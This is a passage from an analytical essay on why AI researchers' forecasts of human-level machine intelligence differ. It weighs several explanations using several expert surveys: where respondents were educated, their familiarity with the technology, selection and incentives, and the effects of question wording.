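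This makes the gap more surprising, because current surroundings can hardly explain a difference between colleagues in the same laboratory. The gap may exist because beliefs formed before about age 22 last a long time, or because people who studied in Asia stay in touch with the region. Among respondents with a Chinese first degree, 53% told Zwetsloot and colleagues that they had more than a 25% chance of moving to China within three years, although few other respondents found moving there attractive. People who may soon return have good reason to follow events there. But the gap could also exist because the people who leave Asia were different before they left.

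### Other explanations for the gap

#### Who emigrates

Moving to another continent for a doctorate or a job is expensive and disruptive. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within their working life has more reason to do it than someone who expects slow progress. Most researchers educated in North America can enter the field without moving that far. The group educated in Asia could therefore contain a larger share of people who already expected rapid progress, even if average opinion in Asia and North America were the same.

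The migration survey gives this idea some support, since 91% of respondents said that professional opportunities were an important factor in where they would move. But professional opportunities include salaries, supervisors and computing resources, which people can want whatever they believe about HLMI. About a third of the 2016 respondents had barely considered the timing of HLMI, so beliefs about it also seem unlikely to have influenced emigration enough to produce a factor of 2.9. People who are generally confident in technology might instead be more likely to emigrate, and might also give early dates in surveys.

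Comparing people who studied in Asia and stayed there with those who left would test whether emigration or early education explains the gap. If emigration explains it, those who stayed should give later dates than those who left. If early education explains it, both groups should give early dates.

#### Age, employer and subfield

Age and career stage are poor explanations for the gap. In 2016, the Asian group still gave earlier dates in a regression that controlled for seniority. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues added citations, type of employer, conference, familiarity with AI safety and several other characteristics to a model that already included years since a first degree. The coefficient for Asia changed only from −0.47 to −0.50. Working at a university instead of a company had no clear effect on the dates.

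Subfield is harder to rule out because neither regression includes it, and researchers in different parts of AI see very different rates of progress. For example, if people educated in Asia worked more often on image recognition, which was improving quickly in 2016, they might reasonably have expected faster progress in general. Familiarity with their subfield would then explain the regional gap. The later surveys asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, so the data to check this may already exist.

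#### Different evidence

People educated in Asia may also have seen stronger signs of progress. One possible example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul, two months before the first survey opened in 2016. The match probably made a stronger impression in countries where many people play Go, but it is less likely to explain a gap that was still there seven years later. The Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 can't explain the gap in the first survey, because China published the plan a year later, in 2017.

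Later forecasts give weak support to the view that people educated in Asia had better evidence. In 2016 that group put HLMI in 2046, and by 2023 the aggregate forecast for the whole field had moved to 2047. The support is weak because a group that gave early dates for purely cultural reasons would also look perceptive if the field later moved its forecasts earlier.

#### Who answers the survey

Differences in who answered the survey probably explain little of the gap between regions. In 2016, people educated in Asia made up 30% of respondents and 34% of a sample of non-respondents, a difference small enough to be chance. Having too few of them makes the overall forecast slightly late but doesn't create a gap between regions. For that, the survey would need to attract people educated in Asia who expected early dates and people educated in North America who expected late ones. The 2016 invitation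 didn't mention the survey's content, so people had little opportunity to decide whether to respond based on their forecasts.

Nonresponse is a bigger problem for the small group of 2016 respondents whom Zhang and colleagues contacted again. Only 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. This may partly explain why the group's forecasts are so late.

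#### Optimism about AI

If the cultural difference is a general enthusiasm for AI, it should also appear in other answers, and to some extent it does. In 2023 the median respondent educated in Asia gave a 15% chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be extremely good, compared with 10% for North America. But the Asian median was also higher on a separate question about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future, at 10% compared with 5%.

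The answers fit better with a belief that AI will be powerful soon, for good or ill, than with a generally positive view of AI, because people who simply felt positive would be unlikely to give a higher chance of extinction. The answers might also reflect regional habits in using probability scales, which would have little to do with AI.

### A survey inside China

The international surveys reach only people who publish at leading conferences, many of whom have left Asia. A survey within China could show whether early dates are common there or found mainly in this group. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey run from May to July 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT. Anyone with the link could answer, and the researchers shared it partly through the messaging app WeChat. Of the 1,032 valid responses, about 29% came from AI researchers and developers,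 and most of the rest from natural scientists in other fields and people in other professions. Chinese scientific organisations also invited 63 distinguished researchers to take part.

Zeng and Sun asked about "strong AI", which they define as AI that can complete every task humans can, or more. This is close to HLMI, but does not require machines to be cheaper than people. More than three-quarters of the AI researchers and developers thought strong AI was achievable. Participants most often chose 2050 as the date, followed by "after 2120", so the two most common answers were at least seventy years apart even within one country.

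Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than experts elsewhere, which would reverse the international pattern. Their main evidence is that 89% of participants, and 88% of those working in AI, chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. They compare this with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the corresponding date for AI experts was 2109.

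The comparison doesn't support the conclusion, because the two figures measure different things. Walsh asked experts when HLMI would have a given chance of existing, and 2109 was the median answer for a 90% chance. The 89% in the Chinese survey is the share of people who chose any date at all, so it would be the same whichever dates they chose.

The Chinese participants' most popular answer, 2050, is a slightly better guide. Respondents educated in China in the 2016 international survey gave 2044, and Walsh's AI experts gave 2061 for a 50% chance. By this measure, the Chinese participants look fairly typical, and perhaps a little early. But the most popular answer can be far from the median, especially when so many people choose the last option on the list.

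The distinguished researchers did not seem unusually optimistic about the near future. Zeng and Sun asked them what level of animal intelligence autonomous AI could reach by 2030. About 5% chose the human level, 16% chose a rat and 21% chose a fruit fly, while 27% thought that autonomous AI would not exist by then. Yet 79% of this group thought that strong AI should be developed, so many evidently supported it without expecting it soon.

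If a widely shared Chinese belief in rapid progress caused the international gap, it should be easy to see in the Chinese survey, but it is not. This is consistent with the idea that emigrants and conference authors differ from the people around them at home. However, the evidence is thin because the Chinese survey also used a different definition, a different answer format and participants who mostly did not work in AI. It also provides no evidence about India, Japan or Korea, whose graduates the international surveys group with China's.

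## The case that familiarity with the technology drives forecasts

The speed of progress that researchers see in their own part of AI probably affects their forecasts. Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* records two answers from 2013 to a question about how far a field had come in twenty years. Claire Cardie said that natural language processing had covered 20% of the distance to human-level ability, and Wendy Hall said that computer-assisted training had covered less than 1%. At those speeds, language processing would need about 80 more years to reach human level, and computer-assisted training about 2,000. Researchers who used their own field as a guide to AI as a whole could therefore arrive at very different dates without being influenced by other people's beliefs.

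The best version of the familiarity view requires only that forecasts vary in some consistent way with contact with the technology. The people who know most need not give the earliest dates, because close contact can reveal obstacles as well as progress. Contact can mean working on general AI, having many years in the field, having thought hard about when HLMI will arrive, or having access to the newest systems. Few people have all four. A new employee of an AI company may use unreleased models every day but lack a retired professor's memory of two earlier waves of enthusiasm collapsing.

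### Working on general AI

People who work on artificial general intelligence seem to work most directly on the technology being forecast. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares their predictions with other people's, using a dataset of public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. For each prediction, AI Impacts recorded the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

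| Group | Median date in predictions made since 2000 |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers of general AI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

Apart from the futurists, the groups closer to general AI gave earlier dates. The futurists mostly talk about AI instead of building it, yet they gave dates as early as the people who build it. The predictions also span at least 12 years, and people who publish a prediction are probably not typical of their profession.

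Among the most optimistic members of each group, researchers of general AI expected human-level AI only about five years sooner than other AI researchers did, but among the least optimistic the gap was at least sixty years. Few researchers of general AI therefore seem to expect a very long wait. This could be because people who expect one never join the field, but a similar pattern would appear if general AI researchers' expected waits were shorter by a constant proportion.

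The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found something similar when they surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. The respondents working on general AI gave the earliest dates, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They also had a large influence on the overall result, since 72 of the 170 people who answered had attended a conference on general AI. That conference's delegates had a response rate of 64%, compared with 31% for everyone invited.

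In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) suspected that experts with other specialities would be more cautious. In early 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website written largely by academics. Walsh asked about Müller and Bostrom's milestone, which covers only most professions and is easier to reach than HLMI.

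| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

In Walsh's survey, experts gave dates more than two decades later than non-experts did for a 50% chance of human-level AI. In the public predictions, however, AI researchers gave dates fifty years earlier than outsiders did. The most likely reason is that the two groups of outsiders differed. Walsh's non-experts had just read an article about a program beating some of the world's top poker players and about how many jobs machines could take over. Readers who finish such an article and then fill in a survey are probably more interested in AI than most people, and may have had its successes fresh in mind. Whatever the reason, outsiders do not consistently expect human-level AI earlier or later than experts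 do.

Comparing roboticists with AI experts is a better test, because both groups had real technical knowledge, but of different things. Their dates for a 50% chance of a milestone that covers most professions were only four years apart, even though robots were (and still are) clumsy and people who struggle with them every day might be expected to give much later dates. On average, roboticists thought 29 of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades and AI experts thought 31 were, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

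Machine learning was the fastest-moving part of AI at the time, and its researchers may have expected faster progress than other AI experts did. In the 2016 survey, their median date for HLMI was 2057, while Walsh's experts gave 2061 for an easier milestone. If the two groups had agreed, Walsh's experts should have given the earlier date. Grace and colleagues nevertheless took the closeness of the two dates as a sign that experts outside machine learning held similar views.

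Walsh found that people who gave a later date for the milestone typically thought fewer occupations were at risk. Many respondents therefore seem to have had a general view of how fast AI was moving, though we can infer little from their profession about where they got it.

### Years in the field

The main surveys have much better data on experience than on speciality, and they show that experience has almost no effect on the dates people give. In the 2016 regression, respondents one standard deviation more senior gave dates about 10% further away, with a plausible range from 15% nearer to 43% further. Respondents with more citations gave dates about 10% nearer, with a range from 31% nearer to 18% further. These ranges allow for a moderate effect, but not one nearly as large as the difference between people educated in Asia and those educated in North America.

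In 2019, Zhang and colleagues again found that citations and years since a first degree had no clear effect on forecasts. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report that neither time in the field nor citations had a significant effect. The 2023 result is more convincing because 1,714 people gave HLMI forecasts.

These results are limited because most respondents were early in their careers. The median career length was 6 years in 2016, and the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for 5 years. Comparing a second-year doctoral student with someone in their eighth year doesn't test how thirty years of experience would affect forecasts.

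A survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni comes closer to sampling veterans. As Walsh describes it, Etzioni wrote in March 2016 to 193 established researchers who were fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is a harder target than most surveys use. No junior researchers answered the same question, so the forecasts may seem cautious because of the question rather than the fellows' experience.

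### Progress seen over a career

Hanson informally surveyed people with about twenty years in a subfield, asking what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. Hanson also asked them to judge the subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might define it by whatever had since worked and overestimate its progress.

The date then follows from simple arithmetic. If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in n years, the whole distance takes n/f years at the same speed. Since n of those years have passed,

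years remaining = n/f − n

For someone who has watched a subfield for 20 years, this gives:

| Share of the distance covered | Whole distance takes | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 years | 1,980 |
| 5% | 400 years | 380 |
| 10% | 200 years | 180 |
| 20% | 100 years | 80 |

Most of the answers were between 5% and 10%, which implies roughly 180 to 380 more years. Bergal, in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, gives 300 to 400 years for the same answers, but that range fits only those near 5%. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median at 2392, the year implied by an answer of 5% given in 2012. Hanson himself concluded more loosely that human-level AI would take at least a century, and possibly many centuries, at current rates.

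Hanson surveyed only about 15 people between 2012 and 2017, mostly at conferences and private events. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers, which range from less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand to more than 100% for constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding solutions that obey a set of rules. Of the nine whose views on acceleration are known, four thought progress was speeding up, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing down.

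AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) included a similar question for machine learning researchers. Respondents gave the area they had worked in longest and how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered since they started. In this version, n is the number of years each person had worked in the area, which could be 2 or 30.

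| Time in the area | Respondents | Median years remaining, from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more (also counted above) | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |

The overall result, 36 years from 2020, is a tenth of Hanson's. It matches the answers of respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, whose median was 40 years from 2016. But the answers of the eight people with careers as long as those of Hanson's respondents put human-level AI more than a century away.

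#### Why veterans' answers imply later dates

Bergal and AI Impacts both suggest that most of the progress was recent. Researchers who entered the field during a boom extrapolate from it, while those who entered earlier average it with the slow years before. About two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, which supports this explanation.

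An extreme example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a subfield made no progress from 1996 to 2012, then covered 3% of the distance to human level each year until 2016. A researcher who joined in 2012 has seen 12% covered in 4 years, and at that rate the remaining 88% would take 29 more years. For a researcher who joined in 1996, the same 12% took 20 years, so the rest would take 147. These figures are close to the actual median forecasts, which, counted from 2016, were 28 years for people with less than ten years' experience and 146 years for people with at least twenty.

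However, the example also shows a weakness in the method. Both researchers answer 12%, so the difference between their dates comes entirely from the length of their careers. If respondents had only a vague sense that their area had come "a tenth of the way or so", and gave that answer whether they had joined 4 or 20 years ago, the formula would produce later dates for veterans even if they had noticed nothing that newcomers had missed. AI Impacts mentions another possibility, that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

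The rest of the difference between 142 years and Hanson's 372 could have several causes. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named, and many of his conversations took place before the boom had gone far. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggests that such a small sample may have happened to include slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress. Chance could also explain a lot of the difference, since one survey had 15 people and the relevant part of the other had 8.

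The extrapolated dates for human-level language processing now look too late. Cardie's answer implies the 2090s. Henry Kautz, another of Hanson's respondents, said in 2016 that the field had covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, which implies the 2190s. ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Kautz had noticed a clear acceleration over the previous five years, which the formula does not account for.

#### Whether people use what they have seen

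Long experience affects the dates that Hanson's method produces, but seniority made no clear difference to the HLMI dates that researchers gave directly in surveys. This is a problem for the familiarity view, because veterans of the slow years should give later dates if they base their forecasts on the progress they witnessed. They may have decided that those years are a poor guide to the future, which would be a sensible use of their experience. Or they may not think about their own subfield when they give a date in a survey.

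Zhang and colleagues found some support for the second possibility in 2019. Respondents who expected narrow milestones soon, such as an AI that writes a bestselling novel, were no more likely than others to expect human-level AI soon. A researcher who sees rapid progress everywhere would presumably expect both earlier. However, each respondent forecast only three milestones, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed.

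### Thought given to the question

Having thought carefully about HLMI is arguably the most relevant kind of familiarity. In 2016, 39% of respondents said they had thought about the timing "a lot" or "a great deal". It is still unclear whether their forecasts differed from everyone else's, because neither the 2016 paper nor the 2023 paper breaks down HLMI dates by how much thought respondents had given the question. This is probably the most useful comparison missing from the published results, and it should be possible with the public data from 2023.

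The closest published substitute is a 2019 question about familiarity with AI safety, a field in which people often discuss the arrival of HLMI. For each step up the familiarity scale, forecast dates were about 16% further away, with a plausible range from 7% nearer to 43% further. The effect may well be zero. If there is one, it probably isn't that reading about AI safety convinces people HLMI is imminent.

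The 2023 survey compared people by how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, but only on whether they expected the outcome to be good or bad. Those who had thought more gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, compared with 5% for those who had thought less. Other figures on the same subject contradict each other. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%, but in another, the same group's median is 5%. These can't both be right, since at most half of a group can be above its median. Grace and colleagues also point out that people may think a lot about AI because they are already worried about it, so even a reliable difference would not show that thinking about AI changes people's views.

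*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey that asked 111 AI experts how well they knew concepts from machine learning and from the debate about AI's future. All of them knew about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The safety researchers knew the safety concepts much better than the other experts did, and the machine learning concepts slightly less well.

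The experts also rated the statement that general AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.9, people in industry 2.9 and academics 3.2. Familiarity with the debate was therefore associated with a much larger difference than working in industry was. But there were only about ten safety researchers, most from a single AI safety fellowship, which few people would join if they thought the subject wasn't worth worrying about. The statement also combines a belief about timing with a judgement about priorities, so the ratings aren't forecasts.

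### Access to the newest systems

In 2016, most of what was known about the best AI systems was in published papers. Since then, the leading companies have begun to keep their strongest models internal for months before release, so outsiders learn what those models can do later than staff. If familiarity affects forecasts at all, it should now lead staff and outsiders to forecast differently.

In early 2025, the people who run these companies were typically predicting general AI within two to five years. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts such statements with the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which expected much slower progress. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert date was still 2050, even for non-physical work alone.

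Company staff and academics are also divided over whether AI will soon automate AI research, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study. People inside the companies described watching one objection after another turn out to be false over several years. One participant found it ironic that academics seemed less well informed than many politicians and members of the public. Both accounts attribute the divide to familiarity with the technology, and both come from people who claim to have that familiarity.

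The academics' side of the divide seems more cultural. Participants described universities as sceptical, shaped by decades of broken promises about AI and by a peer review system that rewards criticism. One called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where a person who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. Some also saw talking about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, as a professional risk. If they are right, two researchers with the same evidence could give different dates because one works at a company and the other at a university. Companies have a culture too, and their staff may find it just as awkward to tell colleagues that HLMI is a century away.

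Surveys that compare industry with academia find a much smaller difference than the interviews suggest. In 2019, academics gave dates about 19% further away than people in industry, with a plausible range from 16% nearer to 70% further. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its panel. That result counts against the familiarity view, since most economists have never trained a large model. But the panellists are prominent experts who answer questions about AI every few months, so they have probably all thought about it a good deal.

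"Industry" may also be too broad a category to settle the question, since it can include both people who adapt old models for insurance firms and people who test unreleased ones at leading laboratories. The divide in the interviews is between the second group and everyone else, and a survey that combines the two groups could easily miss it.

### Whether optimists choose the work

A group may also give early dates because people who already expect them are more likely to join it. Some interviewees at AI companies made this point, describing "deep believers" who leave universities for the leading laboratories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the overrepresentation of optimistic researchers as a possible weakness of expert surveys.

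Selection can create a large gap even if nobody is biased and nobody learns anything. For example, a quarter of a group of students might expect HLMI within 20 years, half within 40 and three-quarters within 80. If the half with the earlier dates go into general AI and the rest go elsewhere, the median forecast will be 20 years in general AI and 80 years outside it. Career choices also depend on many other things, so the real sorting would be weaker. But in the public predictions, the gap between researchers of general AI and other AI researchers was only 18 years, which weak sorting could produce.

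The objection is weaker for AI research as a whole. If optimism drew people into the field, AI experts should expect human-level AI sooner than the public does, but in Walsh's survey they expected it more than twenty years later than the public did. Perhaps reading the news made the public even more optimistic, or the experts started out hopeful and became more cautious through their work. Most people who study machine learning probably choose it because it is interesting or well paid, without considering when human-level AI will arrive.

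Separating selection from learning requires following the same people as they gain experience. In these surveys, this is possible only for the 49 people matched between 2016 and 2019, and their forecasts moved later if they moved at all. That result does not support the idea that more time in the field leads people to predict earlier dates. However, all 49 had joined the field before the first survey, and hardly anyone in 2019 had access to systems like those inside the leading companies today. Surveying researchers before and after they moved from a university to one of these companies would be much more informative.

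#### Interests at stake

Company leaders also benefit if people believe their forecasts, because an early date can attract investors and staff. Sceptical interviewees said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors instead of reviewers. This is a good reason to discount what chief executives say in public. It applies less to engineers who answer anonymous surveys, although those with shares in their company may still find it easier to believe that it will succeed.

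Academics have interests too, since reviewers reward criticism and a failed prediction of imminent HLMI would be embarrassing. Incentives could therefore be making academics' forecasts later and company staff's forecasts earlier, but this doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. AI experts as a whole have tended to underestimate recent progress, which gives company staff some support. That record makes it harder to dismiss every early date as salesmanship, though it doesn't show that a forecast of two years is right.

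### The certainty trough

In the explanations so far, more contact with the technology leads to either earlier or later dates. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a different pattern, which concerns confidence rather than dates. His history of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), examines how much people trusted the official figures for missile accuracy. The engineers who produced the figures had doubts because they knew how much judgement went into them. People who were committed to the missile programmes but had no part in producing the figures trusted them much more. Critics who distrusted the programmes, or who preferred bombers with human crews, also had serious doubts.

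Uncertainty is therefore high among the people closest to the work and those furthest from it, and low among those in between. MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. In AI, the people who train and test the newest models would be closest, and academics committed to other approaches would be furthest away. Executives, investors and keen followers of AI news would be in the trough.

This could explain why comparisons between experts and outsiders give contradictory results. Walsh's readers and the futurists would be in the trough, close enough to hear about every success but not to see the failures behind it. The outsiders who gave a median date of 2101 would be beyond it. The explanation may be too convenient, because it is easy to decide where a group belongs after seeing its answers.

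Walsh's data allow a rough check of each group's confidence, since a confident person should give a narrow range between the dates for a 10% and a 90% chance. The median answers to those two questions were 34 years apart for the non-experts, 74 for the AI experts and 85 for the roboticists. However, the non-experts also expected the milestone sooner, and ranges tend to shrink as the expected date gets closer. Measured in years from 2017, the 90% date was 4.8 times as far away as the 10% date for the non-experts, 5.1 times for the AI experts and 6.3 times for the roboticists. On this measure, the non-experts were hardly more certain than the AI experts.

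The interviews fit the trough even less well, because the people closest to the newest systems sounded impressed rather than doubtful. One reason may be that nobody knows HLMI the way the engineers knew missile accuracy. The engineers had produced the figures and knew their weak points. A researcher at an AI company may know exactly how a model got its test scores, and may distrust some of them, but has no comparable inside knowledge of how many years away HLMI is.

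## The view that many answers are produced by the question

Someone who has never worked out when HLMI will arrive can still fill in three boxes on a form by recalling a headline, picking a round number, or taking a hint from the figures next to the boxes. If most respondents do this, the same person would have given a different date if the question had been worded differently, and there may be no settled forecast for culture or familiarity to explain.

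Grace suspects that many respondents answer in roughly this way. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris in 2018, Grace said they were likely "barely giving it any thought". The team had aimed for a survey of about 12 minutes, which left little time for each question. There were signs of haste in 2023 too. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 of about 2,750 people because those respondents gave a milestone a lower chance of arriving within a longer period than within a shorter one, which is impossible.

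A quick answer proves little by itself, since a person with a firm opinion can write it down in ten seconds. Rewording the question is a better test, because people with a settled forecast should give roughly the same date under any wording that describes the same event.

### Tasks or occupations

A random subset of respondents forecast the full automation of labour instead of HLMI. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. It might come slightly earlier, because AI Impacts (2022) asked when machines "could be built" to do each occupation, while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work.

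Respondents nevertheless put full automation much further away.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years | 122 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 37 years | 142 years | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 24 years | 93 years | 3.9 |

Only 97 people forecast full automation in 2016, but 774 did in 2023, when the ratio between the full automation and HLMI forecasts was larger. The gap is even wider in some of the raw answers. In 2016, according to Grace, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, while the median chance of full automation was 0.01%.

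Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and the two questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The full automation question also came after questions about particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher and, finally, an occupation that respondents expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just answered that mathematicians' work will not be automatable for another century can hardly say that all work will be automatable in 30 years.

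Before the 2016 survey, Grace's team interviewed an AI researcher who predicted that a question about occupations would get a very different answer. He thought people took "human level" to mean the level of a person with no particular skills, so they could expect human-level AI in 20 years and an AI able to do research in 60. The team tried to rule out this reading, but Grace told Wiblin that people don't read questions very carefully. If the researcher was right, many respondents gave coherent forecasts, but for an easier milestone than the one the survey described.

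This possibility is easy to miss in later accounts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 2023 gap but describes HLMI using an older definition, which requires machines only to match a typical human in most professions. It would make sense to expect HLMI long before full automation under that definition, but not under the one respondents saw.

The choice of question also affects what the public hears. Of the 20 articles Adamczewski looked at that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported either forecast, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for HLMI. When Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight and used medians instead of averages, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073.

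### Years or probabilities

Respondents asked for a number of years (the year format) and those asked for a probability (the probability format) should also give matching results. In 2016, the median year-format answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years. Half of that group therefore put the 50% point at 40 years or sooner, so the median probability-format answer for HLMI within 40 years should have been about 50%, but it was 30%.

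In the 2016 regression by Grace and colleagues, the year format shortened forecasts by about 29% (coefficient −0.34, standard error 0.17), with a plausible range from almost nothing to about half. Later surveys found larger effects. For 2019, Zhang and colleagues report forecasts 57% shorter in the year format, but the reduction is about 43% if they again read a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022) gives forecasts of 29 years for the year format and 46 for the probability format. In 2023, the forecasts were 17 and 34 years.

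Grace tentatively suggests that people prefer to give low probabilities whenever they can. Someone asked how likely human-level AI is within 40 years can answer 20%. But someone asked when it will be 90% likely has to name a number of years, and may say 50 even though they would have given a low probability if asked about 50 years.

Organisers of earlier expert surveys generally asked about something like HLMI and used the year format. Grace pointed out to Wiblin that this combination produces the earliest dates. Some of the older forecasts might have been decades later if the organisers had asked about occupations or asked for probabilities.

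### How wording compares with region

The wording effects are causal, unlike the regional gap, because random assignment makes the groups that see each version alike in other respects. For HLMI and full automation, though, any part of the question block could be the cause, including the sequence of jobs.

| Comparison | Survey | Later forecast divided by earlier | Assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
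| Full automation and HLMI | 2016 | 2.7 | Yes |
| North America and Asia, on HLMI | 2016 | 2.5 | No |
| Probability format and year format | 2016 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Full automation and HLMI | 2023 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Probability format and year format | 2023 | 2.0 | Yes |
| All other regions and Asia, on HLMI | 2023 | About 1.6 (estimate) | No |

In 2016, replacing one definition with another that should give almost the same date changed the average forecast by a factor of 2.7, which is about as large as the factor of 2.5 between North America and Asia. If a few sentences can change the forecast that much, something equally slight could explain the regional gap, so the gap is weaker evidence of deeply held regional beliefs.

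### Whether respondents have no forecast

Adamczewski notes that, because wording has such large effects, purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. That description may go too far.

One problem is that the format effect also appears where researchers should have firmer views. Grace and colleagues found it in all their prediction questions in 2016, including those about narrow tasks. Adamczewski describes a clear case from 2023. When asked for the chance that machines could take over the job of retail salesperson within 20 years, the median respondent said 50%. When respondents were instead asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, 20 years was later than about 85% of the answers. Grace's team had seen the same pattern in pilot tests with workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.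 An effect this general may come from how people turn beliefs into numbers, which would distort settled forecasts as well as improvised ones.

Some rewording makes little or no difference to the answers. In 2023, half the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example, about bias in AI models, which had no detectable effect on how much they thought society should prioritise such research. Respondents also gave median answers of 5% or 10% to three differently worded questions about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. These answers are fairly consistent, though other kinds of prompt might still sway respondents. Grace and colleagues describe another study in which college graduates' estimates of the extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first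 saw the odds of other unlikely events.

Forecasts also changed between 2022 and 2023, when the wording stayed almost the same. After Grace and colleagues removed the most extreme answers, the average date for a 50% chance of HLMI in the year format alone was about 12 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, and the date for full automation was about 38 years earlier. Respondents must have been drawing on something besides the wording. But they didn't need a settled forecast to do so, because someone improvising an answer in October 2023 would probably have had ChatGPT in mind.

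The wording experiments also explain little of the disagreement between individuals. Among people who read the same year-format question in 2023, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years. If answers in the probability format were equally spread out but twice as far away, the format would account for only about 12% of the variation in forecasts, measured on a logarithmic scale. People who improvise their answers can improvise different ones, so the other 88% is not evidence for or against this explanation.

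A more direct test would be to ask the same people the same question twice, a week or two apart. Large changes in their answers would show that many had no stable forecast. The surveys' closest equivalent is the 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, but three years is long enough for people to change their minds for good reasons.

Culture and familiarity can still influence answers that experts improvise. A person with no forecast has to make one from what comes to mind, which may depend on where they studied. Someone who works on fast-moving systems will also think of different examples. This third explanation therefore competes with the other two only if what comes to mind is largely arbitrary.

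### Whether wording could create the regional gap

Random assignment also limits how much wording can explain. People from every region had the same chance of getting each format, so the formats should make forecasts less consistent within every region without creating a gap between regions. Small groups can be unbalanced by chance, but the effect would be small. If 60% of respondents educated in Asia had got the year format in 2016, compared with 40% of those educated in North America, the imbalance would have created a gap of about 7%. The regional gap also remains when the regression controls for format.

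Randomisation doesn't help if people from different regions read the same sentence differently. Perhaps people educated in Asia more often took HLMI to mean the level of an ordinary, unskilled person, and so gave earlier dates. The gap between forecasts under the two definitions gives a rough idea of how common this misreading would have to be. If taking HLMI for an easier milestone makes a forecast 2.7 times shorter, the share of people who misread it would have to be about 90 percentage points higher among those educated in Asia to produce the whole 2.5-fold gap of 2016, which is hard to believe. For the smaller gap of 2023, and that year's ratio of 3.9, a difference of about 35 points would be enough, which is still large but conceivable.

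There are two reasons to doubt that this is the main cause. First, people educated in Asia also gave earlier dates for full automation, a question whose sequence of jobs leaves less room for the easier reading. Second, one likely difference in interpretation would tend to make their HLMI dates later. HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, and wages are lower in much of Asia than in North America, so respondents who had Asian wages in mind were considering a harder target. AI Impacts let respondents comment on how they had interpreted the full automation question. Similar comments on HLMI, sorted by region, would be better evidence than any of these calculations.

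### Habits in using probabilities

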